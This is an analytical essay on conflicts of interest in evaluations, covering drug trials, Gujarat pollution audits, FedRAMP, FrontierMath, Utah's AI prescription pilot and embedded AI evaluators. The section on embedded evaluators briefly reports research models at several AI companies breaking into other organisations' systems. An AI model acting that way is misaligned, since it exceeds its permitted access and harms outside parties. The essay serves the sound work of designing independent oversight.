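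How far a reader should trust a favourable company-funded result depends on which of the two explanations is right. Suppose 60 of 100 independent studies are favourable, and 54 of those 60 (90%) are right. Suppose also that 76 of 100 company-funded studies are favourable. If the extra 16 are all wrong, only 71% of the favourable company-funded results are right (54 of 76). If companies instead chose better products and tested them just as fairly, more than 90% are right. The risk ratio is the same in both cases, so a reader can't use it to decide how far to discount a company's result.

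*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. The studies without company money found larger effects. Yet 18 of 19 company-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, though that difference could be due to chance. A published paper's conclusions are mainly for other people, but a company that uses animal tests to decide whether to pay for human trials loses money if the measurements mislead it, which may be why they weren't inflated.

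More openness about methods may not close the gap either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, because successful trials attract more citations. Trials with a publicly available protocol favoured the sponsor no less often (90%) than those without one (84%). A company can publish its protocol and still choose a design that suits its product.

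### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed the rules for paying evaluators at a random half of the factories, which the medical comparisons could not do. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

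Since 1996, plants like these had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, take air and water samples, and report to the plant and the regulator. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off an auditor for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one properly at a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

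The experiment made four changes:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees according to accuracy |

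Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limits, but only 56% of the repeat readings were. Under the reformed system, the figures were about 67% and 62%. The reforms therefore removed roughly 80% of the false reports of compliance.

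Auditors' readings for particles in boiler smoke under the old system look especially suspicious. Auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the repeat readings put only 19% there. The repeat readings also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring, so even some plants that met the limit got invented readings. Under the reforms, auditors still put 39% of plants just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

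Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. So a better pool of auditors under the reformed system doesn't explain the result. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they reported more of it when the plant no longer chose and paid them and somebody might check their work.

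Plants under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution, but the paper found a clear reduction only in water pollution. The estimate also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

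The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the same reforms might have produced accurate reports without reducing pollution.

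Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from breaking the financial tie between plant and auditor. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some probably depend on the others. An auditor paid from a central fund could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and one chosen by the plant would still want a reputation for leniency. The fee also nearly doubled, so auditors could afford to do the work.

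Two findings hint at the effects of the separate parts. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. But the researchers also reassigned auditors then and showed them their first-year accuracy, and either could have contributed to the rise. Also, auditors working under the old system seemed to report more accurately after a college had recently repeated one of their readings at the same plant. If that is right, surprise checks help even when the plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

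The old system was also unusually bad, since all sides already agreed that its audits were unreliable. A drug company's trial or a developer's AI pilot is unlikely to contain as many invented numbers. The experiment is still much better evidence about cause than the medical comparisons, because plants were randomly assigned to the old or new rules. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warned that results might fade after two years, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives auditors and officials no choice about who audits whom.

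### Assessors of government cloud services

Companies that sell cloud computing to the American government still hire and pay the firms that assess their security. FedRAMP, a small federal programme, accredits those firms, reviews their work and authorises the cloud services. In 2026, the investigative newsroom ProPublica described how FedRAMP handled GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data.

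According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two assessors hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from the company. FedRAMP knew that assessors might have a conflict of interest because their clients paid them, so it had encouraged them to pass on criticisms they were unwilling to put in an official report or raise with those clients. People who worked with the programme said this back channel revealed problems the government might otherwise have missed, but also undermined the point of having independent assessors.

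The firms and agencies involved dispute much of this. Kratos stands by its official assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it was cooperative and knew of no back channel. The agency that houses FedRAMP says the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards. The account of what the assessors said in private comes from an unnamed former official, so it is weaker evidence than the repeat readings in Gujarat. But a back channel for bad news suggests that FedRAMP didn't expect the official reports to contain all of it.

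Using reviewers whom Microsoft did not pay didn't solve the problem either. FedRAMP's own staff spent 480 hours on GCC High and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but ended the review in October 2023 because they still lacked diagrams showing where data was encrypted. A new team resumed work in 2024, examined only two of the many services, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High that December anyway and warned agencies about unknown risks.

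FedRAMP approved GCC High largely because agencies were already using it. The Justice Department had installed the product in 2020, before the review, and later pressed FedRAMP to approve it. Removing the system would have been expensive, and a refusal would have reflected badly on the officials who chose it. A customer that adopts a product before its evaluation is finished therefore has its own stake in a good result, even if the vendor pays it nothing. A hospital or state government that hosts an AI pilot can be in the same position.

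*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) draws lessons from cloud computing for the government's adoption of AI. One concerns assessors who are paid by the companies they assess. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and its smallest budget in a decade, so it has less capacity to check those assessors' reports.

### Telling people who paid

The simplest remedy is to disclose who paid for an evaluation and let readers take that into account. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, tested whether doctors do this. They gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and randomly varied each trial's quality and funding source. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. But when a drug company had paid for a trial, they rated it as less rigorous, believed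 it less and were less willing to prescribe the drug, regardless of the trial's quality.

This result may partly reflect a demand effect. The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains. Some may have marked down the industry trials because they thought a careful doctor ought to.

Experiments that hid their purpose found a much smaller effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) gave Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a made-up trial of an antipsychotic drug. Those who saw that a company had funded it rated its credibility 4.64 out of 10, and the others rated it 4.76, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked afterwards, the same psychiatrists agreed strongly that companies can influence results, averaging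 8 out of 10, but they hadn't applied that knowledge when rating the trial.

In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested summaries of 75 real company-funded trials on 354 French family doctors. Naming the funder made no clear difference to the doctors' confidence. Disclosing the trial authors' financial ties as well lowered it by 0.4 points out of 10 compared with no disclosure, though this difference could also be due to chance. The study could have missed a small effect. All the participants had part-time university posts, so they may have been more used to reading research than most doctors.

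Some extra doubt about a company-funded trial is reasonable even when the trial is rigorous, because Cochrane found that the standard measures of quality don't account for the gap. But a fixed penalty for every company trial would be a mistake, because it would give companies less reason to pay for good trials and make doctors slower to use drugs that work. Readers need to know what the sponsor was able to influence, and they can't learn that from the funder's name.

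Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of coins in a jar after a brief look, with written advice from other students who had examined it for longer. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't lower their guesses enough to compensate. Disclosure therefore raised the advisers' earnings and reduced the estimators'.

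The researchers give two reasons. An adviser who expects to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate, and one who has given a warning may feel freer to mislead. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found support for both in a similar experiment using house prices. The effect on people receiving advice is less certain. When Sah repeated the 2011 work in 2019, disclosure made little or no difference to the recipients' estimates or accuracy.

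People may even follow bad advice more often after the adviser discloses a conflict of interest. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice games with different prizes. Some advisers stood to gain if the person they advised picked the worse game. Among people advised to pick that game, 52% did so without disclosure and 81% did so when the adviser disclosed the conflict. Disclosure made them trust the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable rejecting it because they might seem to be accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

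This pressure was weaker when someone else made the disclosure, when people chose in private, and when they had time to think. A regulator reading a report in an office probably feels little of it, while a clinic manager who has worked for months with a developer's friendly support team may feel much more. Loewenstein and colleagues also found that people discounted conflicted advice better when they saw it next to unconflicted advice, but only if both were clearly labeled, they arrived together, and the conflicted advice was plainly biased.

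Disclosing funding can still help. Earlier research on public warnings, cited in the same paper, found that disclosure tends to work more by changing what the disclosing party does than by improving readers' decisions. For example, a company that must reveal a payment may decide not to make it.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

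Epoch later said its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said the company had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

OpenAI's access to the problems and answers mattered more than its funding. Mathematical answers are right or wrong, so a sponsor can't gain much from lenient grading. But a company that has the answers could train on them or, more innocently, use the problems to choose between versions of a model, and either would raise its score. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the answers, but outsiders had only a verbal promise to rely on.

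Epoch responded by stating what OpenAI owned and could see, and by setting aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model does much better on the other problems than on these, its score on them is probably inflated. With only about 50 problems set aside, however, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points for a model that solves about a quarter of the benchmark. The check could therefore expose heavy use of the solutions but would probably miss a modest advantage.

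In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10% of the problems. This is a rare case in which a developer and an outsider both published results for what looked like the same system, but the tests differed slightly. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. OpenAI's original chart also showed a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing power. OpenAI's 25% score was therefore not false, but it was achieved under conditions that ordinary users didn't get, and it was the number most people remembered.

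Epoch published the lower score despite receiving money from OpenAI. To measure how far developers' results generally exceed outsiders', researchers would need many pairs of tests that used the same model version, problems and computing power. There doesn't yet seem to be a collection of such pairs for AI that could be compared with the thousands of trials behind Cochrane's figures.

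## Which roles to separate, and what that costs

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but its access to the answers was the bigger problem, which a different funder would not have solved. A developer can influence a pilot's result through many roles: choosing the question and the sites, running the system, funding the pilot, keeping the data, analysing it, deciding what happens next and telling the public. Few pilots can take all of these roles away from the developer, because nobody else knows the system as well. The table shows what can go wrong when the developer holds each role, and the smallest change that would help.

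| Role | Bias if the developer holds it | Least separation that would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and primary outcome | It picks a measure on which the product is sure to do well | An outside body approves the outcome and a pass mark before the start |
| Choosing sites and participants | Site selection bias and self-selection | The evaluator draws them from a list of likely users and records refusals |
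| Operating the system | Extra support or quiet updates flatter the product | None, if the developer logs every update and intervention |
| Paying | The evaluator softens its findings to win more work | The developer pays a fixed fee into a fund that someone else controls |
| Holding the data | Incidents and unfavourable records go missing | The evaluator gets the logs directly and contacts participants itself |
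| Analysing | Friendly judges and convenient comparisons | Outsiders judge the cases and follow a published plan |
| Deciding whether to stop or expand | It expands after a lucky month or stops before a bad result | A body with no stake in the product decides on expansion, by rules set in advance |
| Announcing results | Good figures come first and bad ones late or never | The evaluator can publish without permission |

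The developer can keep operating the system, because it can fix faults fastest and an outsider who ran the software badly would learn little about it. The developer can also pay for the evaluation, as long as it can't choose the evaluator or withhold the fee. It can suggest outcomes to measure, correct technical mistakes in the draft report and publish its own analysis alongside the evaluator's.

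Stopping a pilot and expanding it need different rules. Anyone who sees a danger, including the developer, should be able to stop the pilot at once. But a developer could also use that power to end a pilot that is going badly, so it should have to release the results so far whenever a pilot stops early.

If there is money to separate only a few roles, they should be choosing the outcome, choosing the participants and collecting the data. An outsider can redo a biased analysis years later if the data exist, but nobody can go back and count the doses that patients missed or recruit the clinics that the developer left out.

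### Evaluators who arrived late

England's health service tried much of this separation in its AI in Health and Care Award, which allocated more than £100 million between 2020 and 2024. Independent teams evaluated the 13 products closest to wide use. When an evaluation was mainly for NICE, an early assessment identified gaps in the evidence, and the team designed a study to fill them. An advisory group that included NICE, the UK National Screening Committee, academics and experts in patient involvement then checked the plans.

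NHS England reports that some of these evaluators got different accuracy results from the company's own. In another project, an AI tool for analysing stroke patients' scans came in a platform that also let radiologists view scans remotely. The evaluators used interviews and similar methods to separate the effect of the AI from that of remote viewing. A company selling the whole platform would have had little reason to separate them.

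The health service commissioned the evaluators after it had selected the projects, by which time the companies had decided how to deploy their products. That sometimes limited which sites the evaluators could study, whether they could randomise and how long they could collect data. Only two of the 13 evaluations were designed as randomised trials. Most of the rest compared results before and after the AI was introduced, and some of those also used a similar site without it for comparison. Several hospitals had installed the technology before the award, and some project teams didn't want to delay a launch for a trial.

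NHS England recommends before-and-after designs for future programmes, partly because they let companies update their products during the study. That is a weak reason to give up randomisation. If a trial randomly assigns the AI to half the sites and the company improves it midway, the trial measures an average over two versions, but it still compares them with sites that had neither. A before-and-after study also averages over the two versions, and it can't separate their effect from improvements that were already under way at the sites.

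Evaluators, companies and hospitals also disagreed about who should supply and anonymise the data, which was a major cause of delay. NHS England advises allowing at least two years for an evaluation at several sites, including months each for planning, measuring how the sites worked beforehand and letting staff get used to the product. Most of these lessons concern planning, because only four of the projects had interim results when the reviewers studied them.

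The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, is more favourable to experiments. It tells officials to consider them first and to plan the evaluation while designing the project. Software is well suited to experiments because the organiser can control who gets access and when. The guidance suggests random access, waiting lists or, when everyone already has the tool, offering training or encouragement to a random group. It also asks for a precise record of how people did the work before the AI was introduced, which is hard to reconstruct later.

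Such advice helps only if the evaluator has a say before the contract is signed. Ho, Martin and Tagal describe in *The Law of Evaluation* (2026) how a startup offered an American law school an early licence for its AI platform, on terms that prohibited the school from any "test or review" of the product. The school nearly accepted, even though it had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee. It got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. The clause may only have been the vendor's standard wording.

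An American federal agency would have had more protection. Under White House budget office rules, agencies must test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before deploying it, monitor it afterwards and avoid contracts that would prevent this. The rules also call for an independent reviewer to look for gaps in the agency's assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency. Ho and colleagues identify independence and resources as the two main obstacles to useful evaluation. A right to test is of little use if the buyer has nobody to do it, or if the only person available reports to the official who bought the product.

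### Utah's prescription pilot, role by role

Utah's pilot with Doctronic has more safeguards than many developer-run pilots. Its public contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is titled a draft, but all parties signed it in October 2025.

| Role | Who holds it in Utah | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|
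| Question and outcome | Doctronic proposed the measures and the state accepted them | Fix pass marks and measure missed doses |
| Sites and participants | Doctronic approached Utah and proposed the drug list; patients volunteer | Compare them with similar patients who renew in the usual way |
| Operation | Doctronic | Log each version |
| Payment | Doctronic pays for its own physicians' reviews | Pay outside reviewers through the state |
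| Data | Doctronic keeps the logs and reports monthly; patients can complain to the state | Send the logs to an evaluator, who also contacts patients |
| Analysis | Doctronic's physicians judge the cases; the state has begun its own review | Have outside physicians judge a random sample |
| Stopping and expanding | The state can change or cancel the pilot; Doctronic can also leave | Set the rules in advance and give the medical board a formal role |
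| Announcement | The state publishes updates and controls Doctronic's publicity about the agreement | Let the outside evaluator report first |

The biggest gap is that the agreement lists benchmarks for the first phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass marks for them. Readers could therefore count the 91% agreement rate in the five-month results as a success or a failure. The American College of Physicians has also warned that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

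The phases depend on patient numbers as well. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterwards, and then they check 5–10% each month. Fierce Healthcare described a less strict second phase, in which the company would check only 10% of cases. Even if the physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, the limit would be about 0.24%.

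The state has sources of information besides Doctronic. Every patient must receive the state's contact details, so complaints can bypass the company. An outside security test found potential weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system, though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that the safeguards greatly reduced the risk to ordinary users. The office has also resisted pressure to approve more renewals quickly. It called the system's excess caution "appropriate and welcome" at this stage, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

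Yet Doctronic supplied the analysis of how serious its disagreements with physicians were, and the office and the company have changed the scope of data collection by agreement. They began with safety and left most measures of benefit for later. That order is sensible for patients, but it leaves the outcomes most likely to disappoint without a firm date.

Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs, but the state has the final word on expansion. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said they kept "absolute authority" to modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and reminded the medical board that its role was advisory. The state AI office's director can amend the pilot's methods and safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division, without a board vote. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello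 of Stanford has warned about "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

There may also be no second regulator to catch a mistake. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

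Time is also short, because the agreement lasts 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and the system went live only in January, which left about nine months of use. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to a year. By early October 2026 the wider programme had grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. The state brought in outside evaluators for its new clinical pilots, so it seems to have seen the same gap.

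### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Leading AI companies have begun to offer outsiders much closer access. In September 2026, the heads of several, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says it is fulfilling a separate commitment under an accord with the White House.

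Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make such access produce useful results. An evaluator with office and system access still needs a clear question, the relevant records and permission to publish. FedRAMP's reviewers met Microsoft 18 times and still didn't get the diagrams they wanted. If an evaluator spends a month inside a company and sees nothing alarming, readers need to know what it looked for and how many problems it would have caught.

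The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members evaluate AI systems, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and publish their findings and evidence, with only limited, temporary redactions. It also asks that AI companies not own evaluators, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find. Under its conditions, evaluators would also be protected from retaliation, keep their funding after an unflattering report, and have the same access as senior staff who do similar work. These conditions cover most of the roles in the first table, but the company can still decide whom to invite.

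That freedom matters because an evaluator may depend on the next invitation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, doesn't deal with this. He also says its rules on employment miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. His example is an invented evaluator whose sister runs the company he is assessing and offers him a lucrative job halfway through. Bak-Coleman calls such evaluations "clearly captured". The loopholes show what a better rule would need to cover, though they aren't evidence that any real evaluator has softened a report. A contract that guaranteed access for several years would weaken the threat of exclusion, and random assignment, which Gujarat now uses for its pollution auditors, would mostly remove it.

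Even with good access, the public depends on a few people's accounts. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organisations' systems, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz credited them for reporting it. But he pointed out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified the break-ins. Crash reporting works better because the law requires it and a crash usually has a witness.

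### When outsiders test the wrong version

Developers often object that outsiders don't know how to test the product properly, and sometimes they are right. Before the November 2026 American elections, testers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

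Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers rather than the ordinary website. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's explanation was plausible, since companies often add instructions and search tools to a consumer product that the bare model lacks. If it was correct, the one-in-three rate would describe Claude inside other companies' apps better than Claude on its own site. The rate would still matter to people who use those apps. But if, as the nonprofit replied, the website made about as many mistakes, the missing safeguards can't explain them. Settling this would require asking the same questions on both interfaces on the same day and publishing both error rates with the number of questions.

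Outsiders can avoid this dispute over a product already on sale by buying it anonymously and using it as customers do. For an unreleased system, they can tell the company which version and settings they plan to use, without revealing the test questions, and give it a few days to object. If the company doesn't object, it can't blame the settings later.

Outsiders can also test the right model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before its public release. By then, a dangerous model might already have caused harm inside the company. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is positioning itself as an embedded evaluator. But the incidents at several AI companies in 2026 involved models in testing, so a check just before release would have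 come too late to catch them. OpenAI says it gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5, so earlier access is at least practical.

### Delay, money, secrets and scarce experts

Delay can harm people too. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. If the system works well, a two-year wait for an evaluation would leave some patients without a convenient way to renew their medicines. The company may also have replaced its model by then.

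Much of the delay is avoidable, because an evaluator can work while a limited pilot runs, and only the expansion has to wait. The independent trial in Kenya enrolled its patients in about three months, and the British trial of a lesson planner ran for ten weeks. Two years makes sense for a hospital product that takes months to install, but is far too long for a chatbot that people can start using in an afternoon.

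The cost depends on what the evaluator does. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI, a new institute that promotes independent safety audits of advanced AI, wants $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $460,000 per person per year, and AVERI doesn't plan to carry out audits itself. Checking a prescription pilot is cheaper. If an outside physician needs ten minutes to review a case, 300 cases would take 50 hours.

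Following patients and building a comparison group would cost much more, and the expense would burden a small company more than a large one. If every pilot needed a full independent trial, big developers would gain an advantage unrelated to safety. A shared fund with fees proportional to revenue would reduce that problem.

Few people know how to test advanced models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that make them. A strict ban on former employees could leave an evaluator with independent staff who have little idea where to look for faults. One compromise is to let former employees help find faults while others judge the results and write the conclusions. Most questions in ordinary pilots can be answered without them. For example, a good statistician and a few nurses don't need to know how the model works to find out whether patients missed fewer doses.

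For the same reason, trade secrets are often a weaker objection than they sound. An evaluator can count crashes, missed doses or wrong answers without seeing the code. Secrecy is a harder problem when the test concerns the model itself, because the company wants to protect the model and the tester wants to protect the questions. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations in cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). In principle, a tester can use such an environment to put secret questions to a secret model without either side sharing them. That would have prevented the FrontierMath dispute about who could see the answers, but it wouldn't show whether the tester had picked good questions.

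### Public bodies have interests too

Giving a role to the government doesn't automatically make the result independent. Utah's officials say their only motive is to find the best policy, and nobody has shown that they have a financial one. But the office that judges Doctronic's pilot exists to grant agreements like Doctronic's, and politicians had praised the scheme before it produced results. Kirk Cullimore, the senator who sponsored the underlying law, said in the state's January release that the scheme "helps patients get the medications they need". The office could build a good reputation by catching a bad product, but cancelling its best-known pilot would still be embarrassing.

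The office must report its findings to the legislature. Utah could limit the conflict by asking a university or the state's auditors to write the report on benefits and harms, while the office kept the power to stop the pilot. The medical board would be a useful critic, but it wouldn't be neutral, since its members come from a profession whose work the system might replace.

The US government's AI testers have the same reason as private evaluators to stay on good terms with the companies they test, because those companies can end the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, examines models before their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give it early access, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the president's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early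 Access to AI Models* (2026). The Next Web explains that the center can't delay or block a release and that the companies can withdraw whenever they like.

A commentary in Tech Policy Press concludes that the centre's work may be rigorous but is "not independent of industry influence". It calls for research capacity outside industry that covers public concerns such as privacy as well as national security. The centre also answers to an administration with its own plans for the industry. None of this shows that anyone has altered a result. A government laboratory can also use classified knowledge that a university lacks. But the centre's independence would be easier to trust if companies had to give it access and it had to publish its findings.

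Secrecy makes any conflict of interest harder to detect. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised a planned White House framework for evaluating advanced models because it would reportedly keep the criteria, the evaluators and the companies involved secret. Some details of a test for biological weapons risks should stay secret, but the public can usually be told who the evaluator is and what a model must do to pass.

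### How far partial measures go

Four cheaper measures can limit a developer's influence without taking the pilot out of its hands.

Registration means publishing the plan, including the primary outcome, before the pilot starts. It stops a developer from hiding failed pilots or switching to a more flattering outcome. In the earlier example of a pilot designed to win approval, a passing system had a 50% chance of being safe, and secret retries lowered that to 35%. Registration would restore the 50% but couldn't raise it further, because a developer can still register an easy test.

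Setting rules in advance for stopping and expanding a pilot protects against lucky results. Suppose a state will let a system work alone once physicians agree with 90% of its decisions, but the true rate is only 85%. In a month with 50 cases, the system has about a 22% chance of reaching 90% by luck. If the developer can ask for expansion after any good month, the chance of at least one such month in six is about 77%. If the developer must wait until all 300 cases can be judged together, the chance falls below 1%. The state collects the same data either way, so the only drawback is a longer wait.

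Sharing the raw data lets outsiders repeat the analysis and try other comparisons. They may have to work in a secure room to protect patients' privacy, and the NHS experience suggests that everyone should agree on the arrangements in writing at the start. Outsiders still can't study outcomes that nobody recorded, and if the developer's own doctors judged the cases, someone else would have to reread the notes to provide an independent judgement.

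The evaluator's right to publish stops the developer from suppressing a bad result, but an evaluator that depends on the developer for data or future work may be slow to use it. The right is much stronger when the evaluator already has a copy of the data and has been paid in full.

Together, these measures would deal with most of the problems in analysing and announcing results, at a small fraction of the cost of an independent trial. But the developer could still choose an easy question and keen participants. That may be acceptable for a tool that summarises meetings, since a disappointed employer can cancel its licences. A state that wants to remove the physician from prescription renewals should pay outsiders to choose which outcome to measure, follow the patients and judge the harms, at least before the final phase, because by then nobody will review most renewals before they reach the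 pharmacy.
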